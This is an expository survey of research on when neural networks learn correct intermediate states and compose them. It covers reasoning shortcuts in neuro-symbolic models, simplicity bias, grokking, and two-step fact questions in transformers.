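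Let c be the true state, α(c) the state that the network reports and β the rules. The answers are all correct if

β(α(c)) = β(c)

for every state c in the training data. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, state the condition in this form. If the network reports the true state, α changes nothing. Any other α that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut. In the relabelling argument, the answer map changed to undo whatever had happened to the states. Here the rules stay put, so most relabellings produce wrong answers and training rules them out. On the other hand, α may merge two states into one, which an invertible relabelling cannot do.

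The standard small example is XOR, where the input shows two bits and the answer is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network flips both bits, reading 00 as 11, 01 as 10, 10 as 01 and 11 as 00. Flipping both bits doesn't change whether they match, so the network gets every answer right despite misreading every input. Even a training set with all four inputs doesn't rule out this misreading.

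There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign one of the four states to each input. The answers stay correct if 00 and 11 each go to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each go to 01 or 10. That leaves 2² × 2² = 16 assignments, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each bit without seeing the other, only two assignments remain, the correct one and the one that flips both bits. With three bits and the rule that the answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, four states share each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 assignments give the right answers. But if one shared reader handles all three bits, even the flip fails, because flipping three bits turns an odd count into an even one.

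In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on every possible input of the three-bit task. They collected 30 runs of each kind that fit the data almost perfectly, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When they made the models process the bits separately, no runs learned a shortcut. The results were similar for adding two handwritten digits, with shortcuts in 83% to 100% of runs before the change and in none after it.

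The usual example of the danger is a self-driving car that must stop whenever it sees a pedestrian or a red light. If it reads pedestrians as red lights, it still stops every time it should, so training it on every combination of lights and pedestrians would not correct the mistake. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) considers reusing the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road. The original car's explanations would also be wrong, because it would report a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian.

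The 2023 experiments included real driving scenes from BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Trained on actions alone, a model called DeepProbLog scored 71.4 out of 100 for actions and only 39.4 for concepts. Trained on concept labels as well, it scored 68.2 for actions and 60.5 for concepts. These results are less clear-cut than those for XOR because the model didn't fit the task perfectly, so some of its wrong concepts may be ordinary mistakes. Still, the same network could evidently predict the concepts much better than it did when trained on actions alone, and predicting them badly didn't lower its action score.

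### Ruling the shortcuts out

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that right answers guarantee right states under certain conditions. Each input must have exactly one true state, and each state exactly one answer. Also, when a model splits probability between two states with different answers, no answer may become more probable than it would if the model put all the probability on one of those states. If these conditions hold and there are no shortcuts, every model that fits the training distribution perfectly has the right states.

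When a network adds two handwritten digits, the training data determine how it must read each digit if the same reader handles both images and the training set includes every double. The pair 3, 3 has the answer 6, so the number it reads for a 3 must double to 6, which means it must be 3. Without the doubles, and with only a few pairs, the network can misread digits and still get every training sum right. For example, if 4 + 5 = 9 is the only sum that involves a 4 or a 5, the network can read the 4 as 3 and the 5 as 6.

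One way to narrow down the possible intermediate states is to train the model on several tasks that use the same states. Several pairs of digits can have the same sum, but the sum and product together determine the pair up to order. In the 2023 experiments, models that learned only to add three pairs of digits scored about zero for reading the digits. Those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned both scored above 98. This method requires finding a second task that depends on the same states.

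Other remedies did worse in another test, in which Marconato and colleagues trained the models on just 16 of the 100 digit pairs, none combining an odd digit with an even one. Although all the models read the digits separately, they scored below 1 out of 100 on the concepts and between 85 and 99 on the sums. Training the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts did not raise the concept scores by itself. Labelling some of the concepts and also training the network to use all the digits about equally often raised the concept scores to 88 and 99 for two kinds of model, but only to 42 for the third.

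Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf propose a more modest remedy. If swapping certain states never changes an answer, the model should assign those states equal probability. Given the input 00, for example, an XOR model would assign equal probability to 00 and 11. Its answers would stay the same, and anyone who planned to reuse the states would know not to trust them. The method relies on reversible relabellings. Only four of the 16 assignments for XOR are reversible, but those four are enough to show which states the model could confuse.

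All this assumes that someone has written down the correct rules. An ordinary network also has to learn its answer map, and Bortolotti and colleagues show that this allows many more shortcuts. Their main task is to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. On a small version of it, they count 64 shortcuts when the rules are given and about 100,000 when the model learns both maps together.

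They also use a more lenient standard of correctness. Because the model's states have no given names, the model may reorder its concepts and rename each concept's values, as long as its answer map undoes the change. The double flip in XOR is harmless by this standard. It was a shortcut only because the rules gave 0 and 1 fixed meanings and an outsider intended to rely on them.

One version of the task withheld from training every pair in which an even digit came before an odd one. A model can fit the remaining pairs by reading odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives 1 for odd–even pairs and 0 for two digits of the same kind, but −1 for even–odd pairs, which is wrong. The next table shows the scores, from 0 to 1, of a standard network with a layer of concepts, depending on the help it received.

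| Labels for the digits | Training of the answer map on true digits | Score on familiar pairs | Score on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Only full supervision of both halves gave acceptable answers on the new pairs. On the version without withheld pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues also tried reconstruction, encouraging the network to use all the concepts evenly, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. None improved the match with the true digits, although contrastive learning did stop the network from treating different digits as the same.

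That second failure seems less serious than the first. A model that only has to say whether a sum is odd needs to represent only whether each digit is odd. If it discards everything else about the digits, it will still answer every such question correctly, including questions about pairs it has never seen. Its states are wrong only for someone who wants the digits for another purpose. Similarly, a model asked only about birthplaces could treat Ruth and Joan as one woman.

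### Many questions about one world

Training a model on more tasks should make it represent more of the world, if it represents only what its tasks require. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves a version of this. The paper describes the world as a string of d hidden bits, each +1 or −1. The model's input is an encoding of the bits, such as an image, from which they can in principle be recovered, and each task is to compute a number that depends on them.

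The measure of a function's complexity here is its *degree*. Any function of bits that are +1 or −1 can be written as a weighted sum of products of those bits, and the degree is the number of bits in the longest product. A function that copies one bit has degree 1. XOR of two bits has degree 2, because it is their product, which is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The complexity of a holistic mapping is its own degree. The complexity of a decomposed mapping is the degree of the state map, summed over all d bits, plus the degree of the answer map.

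With a single task, the decomposed mapping is never simpler than the direct one, because the state map has to compute all d bits even though the task may depend on only one or two. For example, a model that only answers questions about where people's mothers were born doesn't need to compute Ruth's age.

A decomposed mapping uses the same state map for every task, so the state map's degree counts only once towards the total. Zhang and colleagues show that the decomposed mapping has a lower total degree than the direct one if the degrees saved on the individual tasks add up to more than d², where d is the number of hidden bits. With ten hidden bits, for example, 34 tasks that each save three degrees are enough, because they save 102 degrees and d² is 100.

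This explains why a model would use some shared state, but not why it would use the true one. Suppose there are two hidden bits, z₁ and z₂, each +1 or −1, and a model stores z₁ and the product z₁z₂ instead. No information is lost, because multiplying the two stored bits gives z₂. Finding z₂ now has degree 2 instead of 1, while checking whether z₁ and z₂ match drops from degree 2 to 1. Each way of storing the world makes some questions easier and others harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, their average difficulty is the same for every state map that preserves the information.

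The simplest solution stores the true bits if simple questions about them are more common than they would be in such a sample. In the main theorem, each task is a random function whose maximum degree is drawn at random from 1 to d, with every degree possible. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution stores the true bits, possibly in a different order or with some signs flipped, but without mixing them.

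The theorem requires some tasks of degree 1, in which a hidden bit is practically the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but point out that such tasks can be very rare and conjecture that many settings could do without them. The theorem also assumes that the model finds the simplest solution, and does not establish whether training tends to produce it.

Even then, which solution is simplest depends on how the network is built. The paper proves that if a network's basic operations make simple functions of the true bits complicated to compute, the simplest solution for that network can be a scrambled version of the world. It illustrates this with networks trained to fit polynomials. A standard network is made of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so it approximates a curve such as x² with straight pieces and becomes inaccurate outside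 the range it trained on. Replacing half of these units with ones that copy or square their input greatly improved its predictions there. The same change helped a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the motion of objects with new sizes and speeds, although the transformers with and without the change had both fitted their training data almost perfectly.

### Learning steps from written reasoning

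Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. They learn to do so partly from examples of written reasoning, which give them more information than inputs and answers alone. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask when such text determines the separate steps behind it. They divide the steps into skills, such as substituting one expression into another, and routing, which selects the earlier result each skill works on.

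Their theorem states that the full range of valid solutions to each problem determines the steps and how they connect, but not the names of the options at each step. School math illustrates two of its conditions. First, different choices must lead to different written steps. For 2(x + 3) = 14, someone who divides first writes x + 3 = 7, while someone who expands first writes 2x + 6 = 14. Second, the context must leave only a few sensible choices. In 58 + 67, after adding 8 and 7 to get 15, one has to write 5 and carry 1.

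A second theorem covers new combinations of steps. Knowing each step separately is not enough for these, because a new problem may require two steps that never appeared together in training. Kong and colleagues prove that the steps will combine consistently if training included an example of each local connection the new problem needs, even if the whole combination is new.

Ordinary training examples tend not to meet the first theorem's requirement, because they usually give one worked solution per problem. If every example that starts with brackets expands them first, a learner can't tell where "deal with the brackets" ends and the next step begins. Reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and is rewarded when the final answer is right, can supply some of the missing variation, but only if the model sometimes tries it and succeeds more often when it does.

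One test of this used 24 functions that transform strings of letters and ten ways of passing results between them. A model trained on worked examples with three functions in a row solved only 4.8% of problems with four functions in combinations it had not seen. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, while the same amount on three-function problems raised it to 42.6%. Practising the functions together evidently taught the model something that practising them separately did not. A similar experiment removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning. Adding them back in single-function problems did little for performance on longer problems, but adding them back in combinations largely restored it.

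The results fit the theory but don't confirm that the model has separate modules. An accuracy of 42.6% means that it failed on most of the new problems, and a model could improve by learning common pairs of functions as units. Kong and colleagues also compared two versions of an open language model on 643 mathematics problems and found that the one with more reinforcement learning used a greater variety of short sequences of steps. This is also what one would expect from reusable steps, but a model that had simply learned more sequences would show the same variety.

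### How far the assumptions hold for real networks

The assumptions are sometimes good enough in practice, at least for small networks. Bortolotti and colleagues included digit addition in their tests because it has no shortcuts even when the model learns both maps. Without any labels for the digits, a standard network with a concept layer scored 0.99 for reading the digits and 1.00 for its answer map. Another type of network, which does not satisfy the condition on hedging, scored 0.80 and 0.75. Both networks predicted the sums almost perfectly.

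Large language models are much further from meeting the theorems' conditions. The theorems mostly assume that each input has one true state, but a camera image may not show the pedestrian behind a van, and "Ann" may refer to either of two women. They also assume a perfect fit to unlimited data. Many facts appear only a few times in a language model's training data, and training may stop long before the model has learned all their consequences. Rydel's simplest networks needed thousands of passes to learn all the consequences in a world with a few dozen facts.

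A less obvious assumption is that the model has limited room for its intermediate state and must compute the answer from it. In the work on shortcuts, the network has exactly as many concepts as the world has, and the answer depends only on them. In the theorem about many tasks, the state map produces exactly d bits. A language model has no such bottleneck. It can represent Ruth correctly and also associate Ann directly with Leeds, and use either or both to answer. A proof that the state must be right because the model has to use it therefore doesn't apply to a language model.

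Ordinary text has some of the features that the theorems require. As Zhang and colleagues note, predicting the next word across a large collection of documents involves a huge number of different tasks about the same world. Text also often states the hidden facts outright. "Ann's mother is Ruth" answers a question about the intermediate state, so it is close to the degree-1 task that their theorem requires and to the labels that helped most against reasoning shortcuts. A model trained only on final answers, such as one that learns when a car should stop, is not given the intermediate facts in this way.

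A network that doesn't meet the conditions may still have the right intermediate states. Rydel's criterion is exact, so if it fails, some solutions that fit the facts break the law, but the network might still learn one that obeys it. Similarly, a shortcut count of 15 means that 15 wrong readings fit the data as well as the correct one, but it doesn't measure how likely training is to find any of them.

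## Which kind of mapping training tends to find

When several mappings fit the training data, the learner's biases determine which one it learns. A common argument is that these biases favour decomposed mappings, because training favours simple mappings and decomposed mappings are simpler than holistic ones. Each premise holds in some experiments and fails in others, partly because "simple" can mean several things.

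### Rare, but short to describe

If objects differ in colour, shape and size, and each attribute has three possible values, there are 27 possible objects. A coding gives each object its own label with three positions, each holding one of three symbols. If the coding respects the attributes, one position gives the colour, another the shape and another the size. There are 3! = 6 ways to match positions with attributes and 6 ways to assign the symbols within each position, so there are 6 × 6³ = 1,296 such codings. Ren and colleagues compare this with the total number of one-to-one codings, 27!, or about 10²⁸.

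These codings are short to describe because they are rare. Once we know that a coding respects the attributes, 11 bits are enough to identify it, since 11 bits can distinguish 2,048 possibilities. Identifying an arbitrary coding takes 94 bits. Clever abbreviations would not help much, because there are so few short descriptions that fewer than one coding in a thousand can have one shorter than 83 bits.

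The usual theoretical measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. No general method can compute it, so researchers use the length of a description they have found. For a set of four objects, Ren and colleagues write a compositional coding as five rules with 43 characters and a holistic coding as four rules with 56. The holistic coding has fewer rules, but each one specifies both a colour and a shape. With so few objects, which coding is simpler depends on whether one counts rules or characters. With 27 objects, the compositional coding is simpler by either count, needing about ten rules instead of 27.

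A short description isn't enough, however, because the shortest coding of all gives every object the same label. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, deal with this by defining compositionality as a ratio:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

Compositionality can be defined as the ratio K(Z)/K(Z|W), where Z is a model's representation of a whole set of inputs. K(Z) is the length of the shortest description of Z. That description gives each input a string of symbols, together called W, and a rule for turning the strings into the representation. K(Z|W) is the length of the rule, plus any corrections it needs. The ratio is high if the representation contains a lot of information but the rule is short. It is low if every input has the same representation, because there is almost nothing to describe. It is also low if the rule is a lookup table,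 because the table has to list every entry. On this definition compositionality comes in degrees, which suits human languages, where most phrases follow general rules but idioms such as "kick the bucket" do not.

### Which labellings networks learn fastest

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tests whether networks learn a mapping more easily when it has a shorter description. Its Toy256 experiment reuses the red and blue boxes and circles from the thesis's example of two-digit labels, but allows objects to share a label. This gives 4⁴ = 256 labellings: 8 compositional, 16 holistic, 4 that give every object the same label, and 228 that give the same label to some objects but not all. For each labelling, the thesis trained a network from the same starting point and measured learning time by the area under its learning curve. It also wrote each labelling as a small grammar and compressed the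 grammar to get a description length in bits.

Among the labellings that keep all four objects distinct, the compositional ones had the shortest descriptions, and the networks learned them faster than the holistic ones. The networks learned the four constant labellings fastest. Across all 256 labellings, description length and learning time had a correlation of about 0.65 in the main setting, and between 0.44 and 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings tested in the thesis. The other three settings all used a ResNet on images. One showed no clear relationship. In the two that used Adam, a popular training method, networks tended to learn labellings with longer descriptions faster (correlations of −0.51 and −0.29). Whether the first premise holds therefore depends on the network and the training method.

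These correlations are also weaker evidence about composition than they appear. Only 24 of the 256 labellings keep the objects distinct, so the correlations mostly reflect how much easier it is to learn a labelling that merges some objects.

The thesis attributes the gap between compositional and holistic labellings to how updates help or hinder one another. When a network adjusts its answer for one object, its answers for similar objects shift too. Suppose the second digit gives the shape. When the network learns that this digit is 0 for the blue box, its answer for the red box also moves towards 0, which is correct in a compositional labelling. If the two red objects have swapped labels, the red box's second digit should be 1, so the same adjustment makes that answer worse and later updates have to reverse it.

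All 16 holistic labellings have this problem. In each, one digit gives the colour or the shape and the other is an XOR of the two, so any two objects that share exactly one attribute have opposite XOR digits. An update to the XOR digit for the blue box therefore pushes the answers for both the red box and the blue circle the wrong way, whereas an update to a shape digit does this only for the blue circle. Toy256 thus confirms, on a small scale, that XOR is usually harder for networks to learn than a single attribute.

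It doesn't show which of two rival mappings a network would learn if both fitted the same data. Each labelling is a separate training set that includes all four objects, so a network trained on a holistic labelling has no compositional alternative. To predict the outcome from learning speeds, we have to assume that the network will learn the faster mapping when both are available. *The Neural Race Reduction* gives some theoretical support for this assumption, since it finds that learning in certain structured networks works like a race that favours shared representations. There is also evidence from training on a single task. When Zhang (2025) had people and networks sort items by a logical rule, both learned simple rules before they mastered the more complex one. The people also seemed to fall back on their early, simple rules when classifying unfamiliar items.

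If training tends to find simple mappings, making networks relearn repeatedly should strengthen that tendency. Ren and colleagues tested this on pictures of objects that varied in size and colour against coloured walls and floors. They trained a series of networks, each first to reproduce the previous network's internal codes and then to do the task. They also added a layer that pushed the codes towards distinct symbols. With both changes, the codes matched the true attributes more closely, and the networks did better on new combinations. Neither change helped by itself. The ordinary network did about as well as the others on its training data, so any tendency it had towards simple codes was too weak to produce a compositional one without both changes.

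### When composing takes less storage

Another version of the argument compares how much two solutions to the same training set have to store. Suppose a network learns 5,000 single facts, such as "Ann's mother is Ruth", along with the answers to N two-step questions, such as "Where was Ann's mother born?" Memorising takes 5,000 + N entries, while composing takes at most two copies of the single facts, or 10,000 entries. Composing may need the second copy because a transformer processes its input through a fixed series of layers. According to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, the earlier layers find Ann's mother and the later layers find Ruth's birthplace, and the later layers cannot use facts stored in the earlier ones. Composing therefore takes less storage once there are more than 5,000 two-step examples, and possibly with fewer, because the second copy only needs the facts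 that serve as second steps.

The networks in that paper learned from about 40,000 single facts and, in one experiment, roughly 274,000 two-step examples. Memorising all of these would have taken about 314,000 entries, while composing the single facts would have taken at most 80,000.

Training doesn't directly penalise a network for each entry it memorises, so the argument needs another reason why it would favour more efficient solutions. One reason is *weight decay*, a common technique that shrinks a network's numbers slightly at every training step. It favours solutions that give the same answers with smaller numbers. This suggests an explanation of grokking, in which the network first fits its training data by memorising it, because that is quicker, and then gradually moves to the more efficient solution as weight decay continues.

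The paper tested three predictions of this explanation, and all three held. More two-step examples per fact should speed up the change, because memorising them requires the model to store more. Stronger weight decay should also speed it up. Enlarging the set of entities while keeping the same number of two-step examples per fact should make little difference, because the amount the model must store grows by the same proportion for both kinds of mapping.

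*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) measured more directly how large a network's weights had to be to produce answers with a given confidence, using networks that had only memorised or only learned the general method. The required size increased with the amount of training data for networks that memorised, but stayed the same for those that used the general method. When the two sizes are about equal, neither solution has much of an advantage, and in at least 6 out of 200 runs the network settled at middling accuracy on unseen cases.

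In these experiments with two-step facts, the solution that uses the least capacity is not always the most general. Suppose Joan is Carl's mother, and her birthplace appears in training only as a single fact, never as the second half of a two-step question. Storing a second copy of that fact would take up capacity without improving any training answer. A network could then learn to compose facts about other families and still fail on "Where was Carl's mother born?", even though it stores both facts it needs.

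### When the shortcut is cheaper

Both versions of the argument so far set composing against memorising. A shortcut can be cheaper than either. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, examine this case by treating learning as data compression. To send someone a list of right answers, one can first send a model and then correct its mistakes. On average, and leaving out the part that is the same for every model, the cost is

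L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the model's description, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that its poor predictions cost. The first term matters most when there are few examples, and the second when there are many.

Suppose a model is asked where people's mothers were born and answers with each person's own birthplace. Suppose also that this shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and half a bit per question to correct its mistakes, while a full family tree takes 5,100 bits and makes no mistakes. For N questions, the shortcut needs 100 + 0.5N bits, so the family tree needs fewer bits only after 10,000 questions. But if everyone in the training data was born in the same town as their mother, the shortcut makes no mistakes and needs 100 bits however many questions there are. The tree would then never need fewer bits, even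 with more data of the same kind.

Marty and colleagues tested their account on networks trained to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In one set-up, the digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. The networks relied on colour when they had few training images and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. When colour was less reliable, they switched with fewer images, as the formula predicts.

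More data can also move a network away from a robust solution, as it did in the other set-up. Each image carried a small watermark that predicted the answer better than the shape did, but only for the sources in the training data. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise many arbitrary patterns. The networks used the shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when they had more. Adding patterns delayed the switch.

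Across all versions of the two set-ups, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, which is unsurprising because the theory compares models that each use a single clue, while a real network can combine clues.

The way Marty and colleagues measured description length also makes this agreement less surprising. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one clue was informative, and added up the extra errors the networks made before they learned to use it. By this measure, a model is simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples. That makes it a practical way to predict what the network will do, but it can't show that networks tend to learn mappings that are simple by some independent standard. Toy256 is better evidence on that point, because its description lengths came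 from written grammars.

A network that has already learned about families from other text needs fewer examples to learn a family tree, so the tree has a lower value on this measure for that network than for an untrained one. Marty and colleagues suggest this as a reason why training on broad data first lets networks learn complex solutions from less data later.

### Separate parts, joint answers

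A network may represent each part of its input separately and still fail to use those parts to produce its answer. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) studies this in *kernel models*, which keep a fixed representation and learn only how much weight to give its features. These models approximate neural networks under some conditions and are much easier to analyse.

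In one task, each of two symbols has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model has to give their sum. The training set contains every pair that includes a 0. After training, the model's answer for a training pair has the form

f₁(first symbol) + f₂(second symbol) + f₁₂(the pair).

A new pair has no value of its own, so the model can only add the first two terms, which would be enough if they contained the whole answer. But training in these models finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, and spreading the answer over all three terms makes that sum smaller. Part of each answer therefore goes into the term for the pair, where it doesn't help with new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

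They prove that the model's answers for new pairs are the right ones multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here S is the share of the representation that encodes each symbol separately, and p is the number of symbol values that appear in training with every partner. If each symbol's share is 40%, the pair's share is 20%, and only the value 0 appears with every partner, then m is 2/3. The model gets every training sum right but answers 2 instead of 3 when the symbols' values are 1 and 2. If four values appear with every partner, m rises to 8/9.

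The leak shows why the meaning of "simple" matters. Adding two values is a shorter rule than adding them and then applying a separate correction for each pair, but the model learns the longer rule because it can carry it out with smaller weights.

In another task, each input has two features and a context that determines which feature sets the category. Lippl and Stachenfeld withheld every case in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. In the remaining data, a model can get two thirds of the answers right from the context alone, by choosing category 1 in the first context and category 2 in the second. This rule is always wrong on the withheld cases. Some models learned to use the context to select the right feature and got all the withheld cases right, while others relied on the shortcut, memorised its exceptions and got none right. Lippl and Stachenfeld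 call the second outcome *shortcut bias*. Whether it occurred depended on details such as the number of layers in the fixed network that produced the representation. When they withheld fewer cases, the shortcut worked less often in training and many more models succeeded.

These models cannot solve some tasks. Suppose one has learned that A matches B and B matches C, and likewise that D matches E and E matches F. It should conclude that A matches C and D matches F, but that A doesn't match F and D doesn't match C. It can score a new pair only by adding a value for the first item to a value for the second. The two correct matches then have a combined score of f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), and the two mismatches have the same total, so no choice of values can score both matches above both mismatches. To reach the right conclusion, a model has to connect A to C through B, or D to F through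 E, which these models cannot do.

Standard image networks made similar mistakes when Lippl and Stachenfeld gave them the addition and context tasks with pictures in place of symbols. Their sums for new pairs were too close to zero, and smaller training sets made this worse. On the hardest version of the context task, they scored below chance on the withheld cases. Unlike kernel models, these networks can change their representations during training, and the theory does not predict when that would help. The theory also hasn't been tested on large language models.

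### One training set, different rules

Toy256 did not settle which of two rules a network learns when both fit the data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this by training small language models to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right method is to find the main clause and move its "does" to the front. A shortcut is to move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Only the first method requires working out the sentence's structure. Both methods gave the same answer for every question in the training data.

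The training data could also include statements that the model only had to repeat. These did not directly favour either method, but they had a large effect on which one the model learned. None of the 50 copies of the model learned the right method when the data had no such statements, or only ones whose extra clauses came at the end. Most copies did when the statements had clauses in the middle, as in the unicorn example. Qin and colleagues argue that tracking sentence structure is an efficient way to predict statements with clauses in the middle. If so, the model had to learn the structure to repeat these statements and could then use it in the other task, much as the theorem about many tasks would suggest.

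When the training data mixed the two kinds of statement, the outcome depended on the random seed. All the copies turned familiar sentences into questions perfectly. On sentences where the two methods give different answers, the copies that settled scored either 100% or 0%, and the rest kept switching back and forth during training. When the sentences had only a few different structures, the models tended to memorise those patterns and learned neither general method.

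Even the seed doesn't always determine the result. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters to do modular arithmetic. One task was to multiply two pairs of digits, add the products and give the last digit of the total. When trained on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs, 4 of 10 runs learned to answer unseen cases, and with 3,000 inputs all 10 did. Ootani then repeated runs with the same seed and changed only the number of processor threads, which affects the order of additions and therefore the rounding. In 49 of 300 cases, this changed whether the network succeeded, but the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of what a method tends to produce.

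Ootani's results also limit the storage argument, since keeping weights small helps only while the network can still learn the task. Increasing weight decay first raised the share of successful runs from 20% to 90%, but increasing it further reduced the share to zero.

### Rewarding only the final answer

The networks in these experiments answered directly. Writing out its reasoning gives a model another way to reach an answer in steps, but reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask when such a reward is enough to teach the steps.

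Ran-Milo and colleagues analyse a task with two separate chains of points. The model sees all the links in jumbled order, plus a starting point, and has to name the last point on the same chain. It may write down other points first. They prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can always give the answer immediately, however long the chains. If the model writes out steps first, a single layer is enough. The obvious method is to follow the links forwards, but a model that moves mostly backwards and only occasionally forwards also eventually reaches the last point and gets the same reward.

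Training finds the direct method if enough of the examples start near the end of a chain. The model then learns to step forwards from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than those it trained on. The training time needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model hardly changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the chain's length. On a long walk, an untrained model will almost certainly jump to another point, possibly on the wrong chain. After that it is equally likely to finish on either chain, so the reward contains almost no information about whether its earlier steps were good.

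The proof covers a simplified single-layer transformer that starts with a slight tendency to move forwards. Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve sets of equations in which some variables depend on others. The table gives its accuracy on the hardest problems, with a complexity of 15.

| Complexity of the training problems | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
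|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did far better when its training included easier problems, even if it never trained on the hardest ones. Greater variety doesn't seem to fully explain this, because easy problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. They say the model completely failed to generalise when trained only on hard problems, which seems too strong because it solved about half of them. Training only on very easy problems didn't work either.

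A language model classified 100 of the trained model's correct solutions to a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies. In 98 of them, the trained model first traced the chain back from the variable in question and then calculated the values in order. The reward did not require any particular method. However, this result covers only steps that the model wrote down, so it does not show whether a model that answers "Leeds" at once has used Ruth as an intermediate step.

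## Experiments that hold back some combinations

One way to test whether a network composes its answers is to withhold some combinations from its training. For example, it might learn that Carl's mother is Joan and where Joan was born, but never be trained on the question "Where was Carl's mother born?"

A right answer about Joan's birthplace rules out more if Joan never served as a bridge entity in training. Suppose the training data included the question "When was Carl's mother born?", which makes Joan a bridge. A right answer then rules out a table of whole answers, but not a second step that works only for people who have served as bridges, such as a separate store of facts about the mothers who come up in two-step questions. If Joan never served as a bridge, that store has no entry for her, and the network has to apply what it learned from other families to Carl's. Researchers usually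 call the first kind of test question "in-distribution" and the second "out-of-distribution". Here we call them questions with a *familiar bridge* and questions with a *new bridge*.

In these experiments the right answers to both kinds follow from the training data, provided that "mother's birthplace" means the same thing for everyone.

### Facts that the second step cannot reach

Much of this work starts from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, which trained networks on single facts about 2,000 invented entities and on two-step questions that drew on 95% of those facts. The other 5% were never used in a training question. The networks fitted their training data after about 14,000 updates, but up to that point their accuracy on withheld questions built from the 95% never exceeded 9.2%. Training for about 50 times as long brought it close to 100%. The networks never succeeded on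 questions built from the other 5%, even after 2 million updates.

This split was made by fact rather than by person. Each entity had 20 facts, on average only one of them in the 5%, and was the bridge in roughly 137 training questions. So nearly every bridge in the failed questions was familiar, and the new element was the fact needed for the second step. A network could have answered dozens of questions that went through Ruth and still fail one that needed her birthplace.

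According to the paper, the networks failed because no two-step question in training used these facts, so training never put a second copy of them in the later layers, where the second step happens. Two further results support this. When the first four layers and the last four shared weights, so that both steps drew on one store of facts, the networks did begin to answer the questions they had always failed, although much later than the other questions. The second result comes from a task with no fixed order of steps, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age. A network can look up both ages in the same layers and then compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough. The networks succeeded on this task even with facts that had never been part of a comparison in training.

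In a harder version, the training data left out some entities' ages and gave only comparisons between those entities and others. The network answered 99.3% of the withheld comparisons correctly, where guessing would give 33.3%. When asked directly, it also gave the right age for most of those entities. This is fairly good evidence of a world state, since the network had to work out the ages from other facts.

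### Two worlds with nobody in common

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, made the test stricter by inventing two worlds with no entities in common. Each has 500 entities and 5,000 single facts, and both use the same 50 relations. The training set contains all 10,000 facts, in sentences like "Ann's mother is Ruth". It also contains 10,000 two-step sentences like "Ann's mother's birthplace is Leeds", all from the first world, so no entity from the second world serves as a bridge during training.

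Zhang and Chen also varied which words the networks had to predict. Earlier controlled experiments trained networks to predict only the last word, which is the answer. Language models learn to predict every word, including many that nobody could know in advance, such as the relation that follows "Ann's mother's".

Zhang and Chen began with three existing designs. The first was an ordinary transformer with eight layers. The second was a *looped* transformer, which runs the same four layers twice so that the second step can use the facts stored for the first. The third, DiscoLoop, is a looped transformer that also feeds its provisional predictions from the first pass into the second. None of the three correctly answered more than 1.2% of the questions about the second world, whichever way they trained it.

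These networks also got less than 32% of the withheld questions about the first world right, so they may have had too few examples. With twice as many two-step sentences, the looped transformer trained only on answers got practically all the withheld questions about the first world right, but no existing design got more than 7.2% right for the second. Even the larger set had only four two-step sentences per fact, and Zhang and Chen note that looped networks in other studies have handled new bridges when they had about 7 or 13.

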